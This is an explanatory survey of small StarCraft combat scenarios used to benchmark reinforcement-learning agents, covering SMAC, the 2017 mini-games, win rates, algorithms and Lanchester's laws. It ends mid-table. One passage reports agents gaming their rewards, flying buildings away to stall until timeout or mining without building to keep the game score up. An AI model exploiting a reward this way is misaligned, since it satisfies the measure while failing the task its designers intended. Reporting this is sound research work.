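# Small combat scenarios in strategy games as tests of reinforcement-learning agents

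## Strategy games and how agents learn to play parts of them

A small combat scenario is a short fight that researchers take from a strategy game to measure one skill of a learning program. A well-known example puts five Marines, the basic human infantry of StarCraft II, against six enemy Marines. Neither side has a base, resources or reinforcements. The program controls the five, and the game's hand-written AI controls the six. The fight ends when one side is dead or time runs out, and a timeout counts as a loss for the program. Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) published this scenario as 5m_vs_6m in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, as part of a suite of fixed-unit battles called SMAC.

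Samvelyan and colleagues built the scenario to test whether teammates that each decide for themselves can learn to aim and move together well enough to beat a larger team. Five Marines fight six identical ones, so they will lose if they merely trade shots. The researchers also wrote a script that sends the whole team against the nearest enemy until that enemy is dead, then against the next nearest. The script won 0% of its games, while the best learning methods they tried won about 70%. Winning therefore takes more than shooting together at the nearest enemy, but we can't tell from the win rate alone what else it takes.

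### The game and its units

A real-time strategy game (RTS) is a war game without turns, in which players gather resources, build, and command units all at the same time. StarCraft II is the sequel to StarCraft, an RTS that Blizzard released in 1998. Each player leads one of three races: the human Terrans, the Protoss or the Zerg. According to *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025), professional matches typically last 20 to 30 minutes, and each player performs hundreds of actions per minute. Players have only partial information because a rule called fog of war limits their view to what is near their own units, so they have to send scouts to find enemy bases.

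Players divide strategy games into macromanagement and micromanagement. Macromanagement covers decisions about economy, production and overall strategy, such as when to found a second base. Micromanagement, or "micro", is the detailed control of individual units in a fight. *Learning Macromanagement in StarCraft from Replays using Deep Learning* (2017) makes much the same distinction. Amateurs and professionals already practise micro in isolation, and some SMAC scenarios are partly based on challenge missions that Blizzard released for that purpose, so the idea of isolating combat did not start with AI research.

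Much of micro consists of a few techniques. Focus fire means that several units shoot the same enemy until it dies. This works because even a badly wounded soldier shoots at full strength while it is alive. The typical mistake is overkill, which means firing more shots at a target than it takes to kill it. Kiting means luring an enemy into a chase while staying out of its reach, and turning to shoot when it is safe.

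Five units matter for what follows. The Marine shoots from a distance. The Medivac is a Terran aircraft that heals, and in SMAC it has a healing order instead of an attack order. The Zealot is a Protoss warrior that must be next to its target to attack, and the Stalker is a Protoss unit that shoots. Both have shields, which absorb damage before health does and recover if the unit takes no new damage. The Zergling is a small, fast Zerg creature that attacks at close range and usually comes in groups. Zealots beat Stalkers in a direct fight, so three Stalkers facing five Zealots have to kite them around the map. Six Zealots facing 24 Zerglings do best by blocking a narrow passage, where the Zerglings cannot surround them.

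### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program by letting it act and scoring the results, without telling it which action would have been right. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes the basic loop, in which the program, called the agent, receives information about its situation (the observation), picks an action, receives a number (the reward), and enters a new situation. In 5m_vs_6m, the observation includes the distance and health of nearby Marines, an action is an order such as "move north" or "attack enemy three", and the default reward gives points for damage, kills and victory. One round of the loop is called an environment step and usually lasts eight ticks of the game's clock. A full fight is called an episode.

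An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions from what it observes. Here the policy is a neural network, and it often gives a probability for each order instead of choosing a single one. Picking orders at random according to these probabilities is useful during training, because an agent that always gives the order it currently rates highest may never discover a better one.

An agent that chased only the next reward would never pull a wounded Marine back, since retreating deals no damage. Training therefore aims at the return, the sum of all later rewards with distant ones counting for less:

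$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} R_n$$

Here $R_1$ is the reward for the action the agent is about to take, $R_2$ is the reward for the one after it, and $n$ is the number of steps left in the episode. The discount factor, $\gamma$, is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a Marine can shoot now for a reward of 1 and then die, or retreat for two steps at no reward and score a kill worth 10 on the third. With $\gamma = 0.99$, retreating returns $0 + 0 + 0.99^2 \times 10 \approx 9.8$, compared with 1 for shooting, so the Marine should retreat. With $\gamma = 0.3$, retreating returns only $0.3^2 \times 10 = 0.9$, so the Marine should shoot.

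A discount factor of 0.99 is common in this work, but it greatly reduces the weight of distant rewards in long episodes. *Two-Bridge* (Panda, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a StarCraft II suite where five Marines can win either by reaching a marker or by killing the enemy. Episodes can last 600 steps, so at the first step, a reward on the last one is discounted to about a quarter of one percent of its original value.

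Most algorithms also learn a value function, which estimates the return to expect from a given situation. Training starts with random network weights and adjusts them over millions of environment steps. The starting weights and exploratory actions involve chance, and a number called the seed fixes this randomness. Independent runs with different seeds can end with very different results. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) reports a median win rate of 84% over six seeds for one version of its method on a hard SMAC map, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points, so a single run on that map would be poor evidence of how well the method performs.

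### One commander or five

A single policy can control all five Marines, or a separate agent can control each one. Under central control, the policy uses every Marine's observations to choose all their orders, so coordination is built in. The drawback is that the number of joint orders grows exponentially with the number of agents, as Amato (2024) notes in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. A living Marine in 5m_vs_6m has eleven possible orders: stop, move in one of four directions, or attack one of six enemies. Five Marines together have $11^5 = 161{,}051$ joint orders, and a sixth would raise that to almost 1.8 million. One way around this is to choose each unit's order separately instead of scoring whole combinations, as the central controller trained by Panda and colleagues does. In their five-against-five variant, it makes five choices among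 14 orders, which takes 70 outputs instead of the 537,824 needed to list every combination.

At the other extreme, each unit learns alone and treats its teammates as part of the environment. This makes it possible to use any single-agent method, but the environment keeps changing because the teammates are learning too. *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) describes a second difficulty, which is that a learner cannot always tell bad luck from the effects of a teammate's exploration. If a Marine's attack fails, the Marine may have chosen badly, or a teammate may have left to try a different action.

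The most common arrangement, centralised training with decentralised execution, lies in between. During training, the learning algorithm has access to the position and health of every unit. After training, each unit acts only on its own past observations and actions. In SMAC, each unit observes only what is within a circle around it. A human player, by contrast, sees what all their units see and controls them all. SMAC's designers say that it is harder than the real game in this respect.

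Each unit is treated as a separate agent, but all the units usually share one network. Samvelyan and colleagues use the same weights for every unit and add the unit's number to its input, so that units in the same position can still behave differently.

The standard mathematical description of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It is a list of parts, and Amato gives nine:

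| Part | Meaning | In five against six |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | The decision-makers | The five Marines |
| States | Every complete situation that can arise, with probabilities for the starting ones | Positions, health and weapon delays of all eleven Marines |
| Actions | The orders open to each agent | Stop, move, attack |
| Transition function | The probability of each next state, given the current state and everyone's actions | The game engine together with the enemy's script |
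| Reward function | One number for the whole team | Pay for damage, kills and victory |
| Observations | What each agent can perceive | Features of the units within sight |
| Observation function | The probability of each set of observations, given the actions and the new state | The limit on sight |
| Horizon | The number of steps until the end | The time limit |
| Discount factor | The weight of later rewards | 0.99 |

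Two features make this problem hard. The whole team shares one reward, so a Marine that did nothing useful receives as much as the one that won the fight. And because no agent sees the full state, agents may need to remember earlier observations to act well. Samvelyan and colleagues tested this by training QMIX, an algorithm described below, with and without a memory component. Memory was unnecessary when each side had three Stalkers and five Zealots, but crucial when three Stalkers had to kite five Zealots. Finding the best joint policy for a Dec-POMDP takes essentially doubly exponential time in the worst case, so in practice researchers use approximate learning.

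### The algorithms behind the scores

Four algorithms supply most of the scores in this literature. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) comes from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. It makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely and the others less likely, while limiting how much any one update can gain by moving the policy. If $r$ is the new probability of an action divided by its old one, and $A$ (the advantage) is how much better than expected the action turned out, PPO maximises the average of

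$$\min\big(rA,\ \text{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where "clip" holds $r$ between the two limits. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a good order that had a probability of 0.10 earns no further credit in that update for rising above 0.12. This brake lets PPO make several passes over the same batch of games without wrecking the policy.

In strategy games, researchers often combine PPO with an action mask, a list of the orders that are currently allowed. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four orders, each with a probability of 0.25, where the third is against the rules. The program replaces the network's score for the third order with a huge negative number, which lowers that order's probability to practically zero and raises the other three to 0.33 each. The central controller in Two-Bridge learns with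 this combination of PPO and masking, called MaskPPO.

Independent PPO (IPPO) gives each unit its own PPO learner, whose policy and value function use only local observations. Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) also uses a local policy, but its value function receives global information as well. Because the value function is used only during training, units trained with either method act only on local observations when they play.

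*Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) describes another method, QMIX, in which each unit learns a value for each of its own orders. A "mixing network", used only in training, combines these into one value for the team. The mixing network must be monotonic, meaning that raising one unit's value can never lower the team's. So if every unit picks its own highest-valued order, the team gets the joint order with the highest team value. However, QMIX cannot correctly represent a situation in which one unit's best order depends on what another does in the same step. Focus fire looks like such a case, since two Marines should shoot the same enemy and it may not matter which enemy they choose. In practice this limitation seems to harm performance less than one would expect. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest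 that a fight unfolds over many steps, which may break one hard simultaneous choice into a series of easier ones.

On 5m_vs_6m, Yu and colleagues report median win rates of 89% for the better of two MAPPO versions, 87.5% for IPPO and about 76% for QMIX. Global information in training made almost no difference there. Win rates for the same algorithm can vary widely between papers. On the map with six Zealots and 24 Zerglings, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues list 80% for IPPO and 0% for MAPPO, taking the second figure from concurrent work, while Yu and colleagues report 98% or more for both. Each comparison allowed up to 10 million steps, so the difference between the papers presumably comes from implementation and tuning.

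Comparisons between algorithms also depend on how much training data each one gets. PPO and its relatives learn from freshly played games and then discard them, whereas QMIX stores old games and reuses them. In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020), Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues therefore allowed the PPO family 40 million steps on SMAC and QMIX 4 million. Yu and colleagues held both to the same limit. Both choices are defensible, but the two comparisons measure different things.

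### What a narrower test buys

Researchers use small combat scenarios partly because learning the whole game takes so much training. AlphaStar, DeepMind's full-game system, reached the top Grandmaster league in 2019, and Panda and colleagues cite an estimate of more than a trillion environment steps for systems of that kind. Small scenarios also make failures easier to diagnose. An agent that loses a 25-minute match may have scouted badly, built too few workers, picked the wrong army or mishandled one fight, and the final result doesn't identify the cause. 5m_vs_6m has no economy to manage, so an agent that loses it aimed badly, moved badly or failed to coordinate, and a researcher can watch the replay to see which.

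The narrow scope of these scenarios also limits what a success shows. A team of agents that wins 89% of its games on 5m_vs_6m has never had to build anything or decide whether a fight was worth having. Samvelyan and colleagues say explicitly that they do not intend SMAC as an environment for training agents to play the full game.

Panda and colleagues aim for a task between the full game and its shortest extracts, among which they count SMAC and the seven StarCraft II mini-games of 2017. Their task restores a long march and a choice between two goals, but leaves out the economy and the fog of war. Their agents rarely won by combat, even with five Marines against three, and most failed episodes ended because time ran out. This places most of the difficulty before or outside combat, which a win rate alone could not have shown. Panda and colleagues interpret the timeouts as indecision between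 the two goals, but the cause remains uncertain because an agent that had settled on a goal and could not find its way across a bridge would also run out of time.

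## What is removed from the full game and what each removal changes

Researchers began cutting StarCraft II into small tasks because the whole game was far too hard for their agents. In August 2017, DeepMind and Blizzard released the StarCraft II Learning Environment (SC2LE), a set of tools that lets a program play through a simplified version of the human interface. The paper *StarCraft II* (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017) reports tests of three neural networks on complete games against the easiest of the ten built-in opponents. Both sides played Terran, and a game still undecided after 30 minutes counted as a tie. Each network trained for 600 million steps, or more than six years of play at three actions per second, but none learned to win a single game.

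Agents trained on the full game failed in different ways depending on their reward. Some received a reward only for the final result, which could be more than 5,000 steps away. The most successful of these learned to lift off its Terran buildings and fly them out of range, and the easy opponent then struggled to finish the game before the time limit. Other agents received a reward whenever the game's own score went up. That score is the sum of unspent resources, upgrades, units and buildings. Mining raises it and losses lower it, but spending leaves it unchanged, because a 50-mineral Marine adds 50 to the value of units and takes 50 from unspent resources. Most of these agents learned to keep their workers mining and build nothing.

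These failures explain why the same release included seven mini-games, although AlphaStar reached the Grandmaster league two years later. Each mini-game is a short task on a small map with its own reward. The table below gives mean scores. The 2017 agents are from Vinyals and colleagues, who also recorded scores for a DeepMind game tester (the novice) and one Grandmaster. *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues, 2018) describes the 2018 agent, which uses a network that compares every location on the map with every other. The time limits come from an online collection, *Community mini-games for pySC2 Starcraft II Learning Environment*.

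| Mini-game | Task | Seconds | Best trained agent, 2017 | Agent of 2018 | Novice | Grandmaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoveToBeacon | Walk one Marine to a marked spot, repeatedly | 120 | 26 | 27 | 26 | 28 |
| CollectMineralShards | Pick up scattered minerals with two Marines | 120 | 104 | 196 | 133 | 177 |
| FindAndDefeatZerglings | Search a dark map with three Marines and kill what they find | 180 | 49 | 62 | 46 | 61 |
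| DefeatRoaches | Fight waves of four Roaches, starting with nine Marines | 120 | 101 | 303 | 41 | 215 |
| DefeatZerglingsAndBanelings | The same against Zerglings and Banelings | 120 | 96 | 736 | 729 | 727 |
| CollectMineralsAndGas | Gather as much as possible from a small base | 420 | 3,978 | 4,906 | 6,880 | 7,566 |
| BuildMarines | Build up a small base and train Marines | 900 | 6 | 123 | 138 | 133 |

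Scores on MoveToBeacon hardly differ between the human players and the best 2017 agent. On DefeatRoaches, the best agent scored more than twice as much as the novice but less than half as much as the Grandmaster. On BuildMarines, it trained six Marines, while the novice trained 138. In the release announcement, *DeepMind and Blizzard open StarCraft II as an AI research environment*, Vinyals, Gaffney and Ewalds (2017) wrote that their agents did well on the mini-games, which is true of some but badly wrong for BuildMarines. A year later, the agent of Zambaldi and colleagues beat the Grandmaster on four of the seven mini-games. But the Grandmaster's scores come from a single player, whom the novice outscored on two mini-games, so they are not a ceiling.

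The mini-games therefore include several kinds of test. CollectMineralsAndGas and BuildMarines include an economy and don't reward fighting. DefeatRoaches has no economy but gives both sides reinforcements. None of the seven is a single battle between two fixed armies, the format that SMAC later made standard.

### Scenarios for the original StarCraft

Small scenarios are older than SC2LE. Uriarte and Ontañón (2015) published a set for the first StarCraft in *A Benchmark for StarCraft Intelligent Agents*. Researchers had been entering hand-written programs, or bots, in competitions and testing them in incompatible ways. The website StarCraft AI lists seven scenarios under three headings. Four test reactive control. In the first, a bot can kite a stronger but slower enemy and win without taking damage. In the second, kiting may win, but some damage is unavoidable. In the third, a worker flees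 from a Zealot it has no chance of beating, and in the fourth, equal armies fight each other. The one tactical scenario blocks passages with neutral buildings and tests whether the bot finds another way. The two strategic scenarios test whether the bot can place buildings to stop an early Zealot attack and whether it replaces a building the enemy has destroyed.

The scoring varies with the task. In the three proper fights, the metric adds up the square roots of the surviving units' hit points, divides by the time taken, and rescales the result between a worst and a best case. Because of the square root, two survivors with 50 hit points each count for about 14 together, while one survivor with 100 counts for 10, so the metric favours keeping more units alive over keeping one healthy. In the fleeing-worker scenario, the score depends on how long the worker survives. In the Zealot attack, the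 score is the share of the four attackers killed minus the share of the bot's own 25 units lost. The scores in the other two scenarios measure how long the bot takes to get past the obstacles and how long it takes to replace the building.

On the StarCraft AI leaderboard, a bot called Skynet came last of four in the kiting scenario where perfect play avoids all damage. In the kiting scenario where some damage is unavoidable, it came first of the three bots with a score. Even two tests of kiting can therefore rank the same programs differently, although four bots are a small sample. UAlbertaBot scored −1 against the Zealot attack, meaning it lost everything without killing anything.

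Uriarte and Ontañón included separate scenarios for strategy in their set. The later combat suites mostly removed strategy. The next table compares what they kept.

| Feature | Mini-games of 2017 | SMAC | Two-Bridge | Full game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy and building | In two of seven | None | None | Yes |
| Upgrades and special abilities | Not the subject of any task | Healing only | None | Yes |
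| Kinds of unit | A few per task | Ten across 14 scenarios | Marines only | Dozens |
| Reinforcements | In the two wave fights | None | None | Whatever the player can pay for |
| Hidden information | Fog in the search task | Each unit sees only its surroundings | None | Fog everywhere |
| Camera | Yes | No | No | Yes, for human players |
| End | Time limit | One army is dead, or time runs out | A Marine reaches the marker, one army is dead, or time runs out | One side has no buildings left |

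### Economy and building

The economy is the most obvious confound in a test of combat. A player with twice the income can waste soldiers and still win, so a victory in the full game may be due more to mining than to combat. SMAC, Two-Bridge and five of the mini-games avoid this by giving the agent its units at the start.

Removing the economy removes all of macromanagement and part of combat. In the full game, units cost resources, so it can be sensible to lose a battle if the enemy's losses cost more to replace, or to retreat and return with a larger army. In SMAC, units cost nothing, and an agent that retreats until time runs out loses.

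The two economic mini-games give some idea of how much difficulty cutting the economy removes. On CollectMineralsAndGas, only one of the three network designs that Vinyals and colleagues tested learned to build more workers and use them. By 2018, Zambaldi and colleagues' agent had outscored the Grandmaster on both wave fights but reached only 65% of the Grandmaster's score on CollectMineralsAndGas and 92% on BuildMarines. In 2017, however, agents also struggled without an economy to manage, and the best one reached 13% of the Grandmaster's score on DefeatZerglingsAndBanelings.

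Even BuildMarines simplifies the economy, since its map allows only the orders needed for the task: building workers, supply depots and barracks, and training Marines. Vinyals and colleagues say that the task would be much harder without this restriction. An agent's score therefore shows how well it can carry out a production plan when the units and buildings have already been chosen.

### Upgrades, abilities and unit variety

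In the full game, two groups of ten Marines may differ in strength because one player has upgraded their weapons. Special abilities also multiply the orders an agent has to explore. Two-Bridge removes both upgrades and abilities, and SMAC keeps only the Medivac's healing. When an agent loses in either suite, researchers can rule out a missing upgrade or a badly timed ability as the cause. But neither suite tests ability timing, which is a large part of micro for many units.

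Volunteers have restored some abilities that SMAC lacks, one at a time, without restoring the economy that normally funds them. *Community mini-games for pySC2 Starcraft II Learning Environment* includes a task in which three Sentries, Protoss units that can create illusions of other units, face five fast Terran vehicles for 30 seconds. The agent should learn to let the illusions absorb the damage. In another, two Terran fighting machines and two workers face four Zerg attackers, and the workers must repair while the machines shoot. In a third, a Colossus, a tall Protoss walker that can step up and down cliffs, faces 27 Zerglings that have to use the ramps.

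SMAC also removes the automatic return fire that StarCraft II gives idle units when they are attacked. Samvelyan and colleagues made copies of the units with this response switched off, so that agents would have to discover tactics themselves, but the enemy's units keep it. Some of a SMAC agent's training therefore goes into learning to return fire, which no human player has to learn.

Restricting the kinds of unit removes the need to know which unit beats which. In Two-Bridge, every unit is a Marine, so Panda and colleagues can adjust the difficulty of combat by changing the number of enemies. When combat wins stayed rare even against a smaller enemy force, the researchers could rule out a misunderstood match-up and look for the cause in movement, targeting and the choice of goal.

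Two of the mini-games show how much the match-up matters. DefeatZerglingsAndBanelings has the same rules as DefeatRoaches, except that the enemies are Zerglings and Banelings, which explode among their targets, and each kill earns 5 points instead of 10. Against Roaches, the best 2017 agent scored 101 and the novice 41. Against Zerglings and Banelings, the agent scored 96 and the novice 729. Changing the opponent reversed the ranking of human and machine, so neither mini-game's score can stand for general skill at commanding Marines.

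SMAC keeps more of this than Two-Bridge does. Some of its scenarios give both sides the same mixed army, and Samvelyan and colleagues point out that agents must then work out which of their units are vulnerable to which enemies and protect them. But agents can't choose the mixture, or change it once they learn what the enemy has chosen, because SMAC removes the economy in which those decisions are made.

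### Reinforcements

DefeatRoaches starts with nine Marines against four Roaches, which are sturdy Zerg units that shoot. Each time the agent kills all four, it receives five more Marines and four new Roaches appear. It gains 10 points for each Roach killed and loses 1 for each Marine lost. An agent that loses five Marines per wave earns 35 points each time and always begins the next wave with nine. One that loses only three earns 37, begins the next wave with eleven, and will probably win it faster and with fewer losses. Over two minutes, a small advantage in each fight can produce a large difference in total score, so the 2018 agent's 303 against its predecessor's 101 does not mean that it fights three times as well.

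SMAC and Two-Bridge send no reinforcements, so every episode starts with a full-strength team and earlier fights cannot affect it. This makes results easier to compare but removes the reason to save units for later. SMAC's main measure is the win rate, which counts a victory with one survivor as much as a victory with five. In DefeatRoaches, an agent that wins its first wave with one survivor starts the second at a disadvantage, with six Marines. The wave design is closer to the full game in this respect, although the reinforcements appear immediately on the battlefield and cost no resources.

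### Fog of war

Switching off the fog of war removes the need to remember what scouts saw and estimate what is still hidden. Under fog, suppose an enemy group is equally likely to be in any of four places. If a scout finds the first one empty, the probability for each of the others rises from 1/4 to 1/3. The player must remember this, and if the enemy can move, the scout's observation becomes less reliable over time. With the fog off, the map shows the enemy's position, so a policy with no memory can do well, and a defeat cannot be the result of poor scouting or an ambush.

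Huang (2021), in *Adversary-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Pursuit–Evasion*, studied hidden information in FindAndDefeatZerglings, where three Marines search a dark map for 25 scattered Zerglings and a new 25 appear once all are dead. In a simplified case, one hunter is after three targets that stand still. If the hunter sees all three, it can work out the shortest route through them before it moves. If it sees only one, it goes there, may spot a second on arrival, and must still explore to find the third. This route will usually be longer, and more calculation at the start would not have shortened it.

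Huang blames the fog for the slow learning on this mini-game. One agent needed 600 million steps to average 46 kills, and another group's needed about 1.26 billion to reach 45. Learning was slow compared with other mini-games, but those differ from this one in more than fog, so the comparison is weak evidence about fog itself. Despite the slow learning, the best 2017 agent reached 80% of the Grandmaster's score here, a smaller gap than on either of the wave fights.

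To find out how good a score could be, Huang estimated how long the Marines would need to sweep the map in parallel lanes:

$$T = \frac{l_x}{U}\left\lceil\frac{l_y}{2r}\right\rceil\left(1+\frac{2r}{a}\right)$$

The map is $l_x = 32$ by $l_y = 32$ units, the Marines move at $U = 3.15$ units per second and shoot to a distance of $r = 5$, and each lane has length $a = 32$. The lanes are ten units wide, so it takes four to cover the map (rounding up from 3.2), and a full sweep takes about 53 seconds. Killing 25 Zerglings takes another 30 seconds of shooting. Huang subtracts those 30 seconds from the 180 available, divides the rest by 53, multiplies by 25, and gets about 70 kills, compared with the best agent's 62.

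This estimate, just above the best agent's score, is too high to be a ceiling because it counts shooting time only once, while 70 kills would require almost three rounds of shooting. If every sweep takes 53 seconds of walking and 30 of shooting, the estimate drops to about 54. Both the 2018 agent and the Grandmaster did better than that, so sweeping lane by lane is probably not the best method. One likely reason is that the Zerglings run at any Marine they see, which saves the Marines some walking.

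A scenario can have fog and still require little reasoning about hidden enemies. Huang's hand-written sweeping program averaged 40 kills, not far below the novice's 46, without estimating where the Zerglings might be. The Zerglings stand still until they see a Marine, so covering the ground in order is enough to find them.

Huang also built a version where the targets are worth reasoning about. He replaced the Zerglings with Drones, Zerg workers that flee into the fog, and the Marines with three Protoss aircraft slightly slower than the Drones. When the Drones moved at random, the sweeping program caught about 51 per game. When a learning agent controlled the Drones, it soon gathered them in a corner of the map, and the catch fell to about 30. The fog was the same in both cases, but it mattered more against an opponent that used it.

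SMAC hides some information by limiting each unit's sight to nine units of distance. It sets the shooting range to six, and both limits apply whatever a unit's normal ranges are in the game. A teammate out of sight looks the same as a dead one. Samvelyan and colleagues made the sight range longer than the shooting range so that agents would have to move before firing. Memory still matters, as their test with the kiting Stalkers showed, but scouting hardly matters because the enemy's script sends its whole army at the agents as soon as the episode begins. Panda and colleagues add that SMACv2, the suite's successor, hides enemies at random rather than by putting real distance between the armies.

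Two-Bridge turns off the fog of war, and the enemy and the marker are visible on a coarse map from the first step. Panda and colleagues still describe a search phase, in which the agent has to locate both and cross a bridge to reach them. They withhold the units' exact coordinates, so the network has to read positions off the map, which tests perception and route-finding. They suggest restoring hidden information in future work. Fog alone might not add much, because the enemy Marines stay where they are until provoked, and a fixed tour of the possible starting regions would find them.

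### Camera control

Fog limits what a player's units can see, and the camera further limits what the player sees. A human sees one part of the map in detail and the rest only in a small overview. SC2LE reproduces this. To attack an enemy that has appeared on the overview, an agent selects its army, moves the camera to the enemy, and clicks on it. Camera movements make up 43% of the actions in the human games that Vinyals and colleagues collected, more than any other type of action.

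StarCraft II also offers a raw interface without a camera. The agent receives a list of all visible units with their positions and health, and gives orders to each one directly. Fog still applies if the scenario has it. SMAC uses this interface, and Two-Bridge sends its orders through it. An agent can't lose because it was looking at the wrong place or failed to select a unit, which helps if the aim is to study coordination. The interface also removes the need to divide attention, which limits human players whenever two fights happen at once.

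Removing the camera also makes comparisons with people much less meaningful. Vinyals and colleagues write that using the raw interface is considered cheating in such comparisons, because it supplies extra information and allows more precise orders than a mouse does. Their mini-game agents used the camera and acted about 180 times per minute, the pace of an intermediate player. Their scores can therefore reasonably be compared with a novice's, but SMAC win rates have no such human counterpart.

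### Removing the fight instead

All these suites remove strategy to study combat. In *Strategic Tasks for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Pocius, Neal and Fern (2019) instead have the game control the fighting and leave the strategic decisions to the agent. They wanted tasks in which a single decision matters enough to be worth explaining, and an individual step or shot in a skirmish seldom does.

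In the economic task, two agents start from equal positions on a symmetric map. About every five seconds, each can produce a group of soldiers immediately, construct a building that produces them steadily, or invest in growth that brings benefits later. New soldiers attack without further orders. An agent that invests too much is defeated early, and one that invests too little is eventually overrun. Since neither agent controls its troops, skilled unit control cannot make up for a bad plan. The reverse is true in SMAC, where good planning cannot make up for poor unit control.

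Another of their tasks removes almost everything except hidden information. Two agents build armies out of each other's sight, and then a simulated battle decides the winner. There are three ways to build, each strong against one of the others and weak against the third, and switching carries a penalty. An agent may also spend a turn on scouting, which reveals the enemy's base, or on counterintelligence, which blocks the enemy's scout. If equal choices lead to an even battle and the opponent picks at random, an agent that never scouts wins half its games. An agent that scouts and can still switch should win nearly all of them, unless the turn it spent on scouting leaves its army too small. The difference in win rate is the value of the information, which would be very hard to isolate in a full match.

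In this design, scouting is a single action that always works unless the opponent blocks it, so the agent never has to steer a scout past enemy soldiers or guess how old the scout's report is. An agent could master this task and still be unable to find the Zerglings in Huang's dark map, or the reverse.

A suite from 2026 adjusts these features separately for each task. Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *RTSGameBench*, test vision-language models, which take in images and text, on a game called Beyond All Reason. It handles details such as aiming and path-finding automatically, and the benchmark pauses it while the model thinks, which removes reaction speed as well. The five mini-games differ in what is left:

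| Mini-game | What the model must do | Building | Production | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-Constrained Production | Meet economic targets before a deadline | Yes | Yes | On |
| Multi-Front Defense | Protect several buildings with a fixed force | No | No | Off |
| Fortified Base Assault | Scout and destroy a defended base | Yes | Yes | On |
| Allied Team Skirmish | Fight beside a computer-controlled ally | No | Yes | Off |
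| Anticipatory Wave Defense | Survive attacks announced in advance | Yes | Yes | Off |

Of the five games, Multi-Front Defense is the most similar to the StarCraft II combat suites, although its difficulty lies in sending groups to the right place in time rather than in controlling each soldier. Kim and colleagues do not claim that any of the games isolates a single skill. They asked people to rate how strongly each game requires each skill, and every game scored highest on the skill it was meant to test but also drew on others. The games also do not isolate the effect of fog. Fortified Base Assault and Anticipatory Wave Defense allow the same kinds of order and differ in fog, but the model attacks in one and defends in the other, so either difference could explain a gap between the two scores.

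## Choosing the units and the ground

In a combat scenario with no economy, a designer controls the difficulty mainly by choosing the units and the terrain. The easiest thing to vary is the number of units on each side. A simple mathematical law from the First World War predicts how much numbers should affect the outcome, and the ways StarCraft departs from it show where an agent's skill can make a difference.

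### How numbers set the odds

The engineer Frederick Lanchester published a model of attrition in 1916, in a book on aircraft in war. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, derives its main result in a few lines. Let $A$ be the number of the agent's Marines still alive and $B$ the number of enemy Marines. If every soldier always has somebody to shoot at, each side loses soldiers at a rate proportional to the number of enemies still shooting:

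$$\frac{dA}{dt} = -bB, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = -aA$$

Here $a$ is the number of enemies that one of the agent's Marines kills per second, and $b$ is the same figure for an enemy Marine. Dividing the first equation by the second removes time, and integrating the result gives a quantity that stays constant throughout the fight:

$$\frac{dA}{dB} = \frac{bB}{aA} \;\Rightarrow\; aA\,dA = bB\,dB \;\Rightarrow\; aA^2 - bB^2 = aA_0^2 - bB_0^2$$

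$A_0$ and $B_0$ are the starting numbers. If the right-hand side is positive, $A$ can never reach zero, so the agent's side wins. A side's strength is therefore the effectiveness of its soldiers times the square of their number, which is why this is called the square law. Doubling the number of soldiers quadruples a side's strength, while making every soldier twice as effective only doubles it.

For identical Marines, $a$ equals $b$, and the number of survivors depends only on the starting numbers. If five Marines fight three, $\sqrt{25-9} = 4$ of the five survive. If five fight five, both groups shrink at the same rate until nobody is left. If five fight eight, $\sqrt{64-25} \approx 6.2$ of the eight survive. In SMAC's 5m_vs_6m, about 3.3 of the six enemies should survive.

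The law also implies that the smaller side's soldiers must be $(B_0/A_0)^2$ times as effective as the enemy's to break even. This factor is 1.44 for five against six, 1.21 for ten against eleven, 1.23 for 27 against 30, and 2.56 for five against eight. So if the law holds, a team that wins 89% of its games on 5m_vs_6m fights at least 44% more effectively per Marine than the script it faces.

### Where StarCraft breaks the assumptions

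The square law assumes that all soldiers on a side are identical, that everyone can shoot from the start, that nobody arrives later, and that movement and terrain make no difference. Researchers have applied models of this kind to Iwo Jima, Kursk and the Ardennes, as *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) recounts, but MacKay judges that they do not fit such battles very well. A scenario with identical Marines and no reinforcements meets two of the assumptions. But in StarCraft, as in real battles, not everyone can shoot from the start, and movement and terrain do make a difference.

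Units that fight hand to hand often cannot all reach an enemy at once. In *Approximation Models of Combat in StarCraft 2*, Helmke, Kreymer and Wiegand (2012) had a Terran force of 12 Marines and four Marauders, which are heavier infantry, fight 24 Zerglings and four Roaches ten times in the game itself. The Terrans won seven times, but the researchers' simplest model, in which every unit deals its full damage every second, predicted that they would always lose. Allowing for range and for bonus damage against certain types of unit raised their predicted chance of winning to only 7%, and also making them kill the close-range attackers first raised it to 55%. Helmke and colleagues point out that ranged units tend to bunch together, which leaves little room around them for Zerglings to attack.

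In the extreme case, each soldier can fight only one opponent at a time and the rest wait their turn. Strength then grows with the number of soldiers instead of its square, which is Lanchester's linear law. Stanescu, Barriga and Buro (2015), in *Using Lanchester Attrition Laws for Combat Prediction in StarCraft*, use a general form that covers both laws, with an exponent $n$ in place of the 2. They simulated battles from the first StarCraft between armies that mixed close-range and shooting units, and an exponent of about 1.56 worked best on average. For identical soldiers, the three exponents predict these survivors:

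| Fight | Linear law ($n=1$) | $n=1.56$ | Square law ($n=2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
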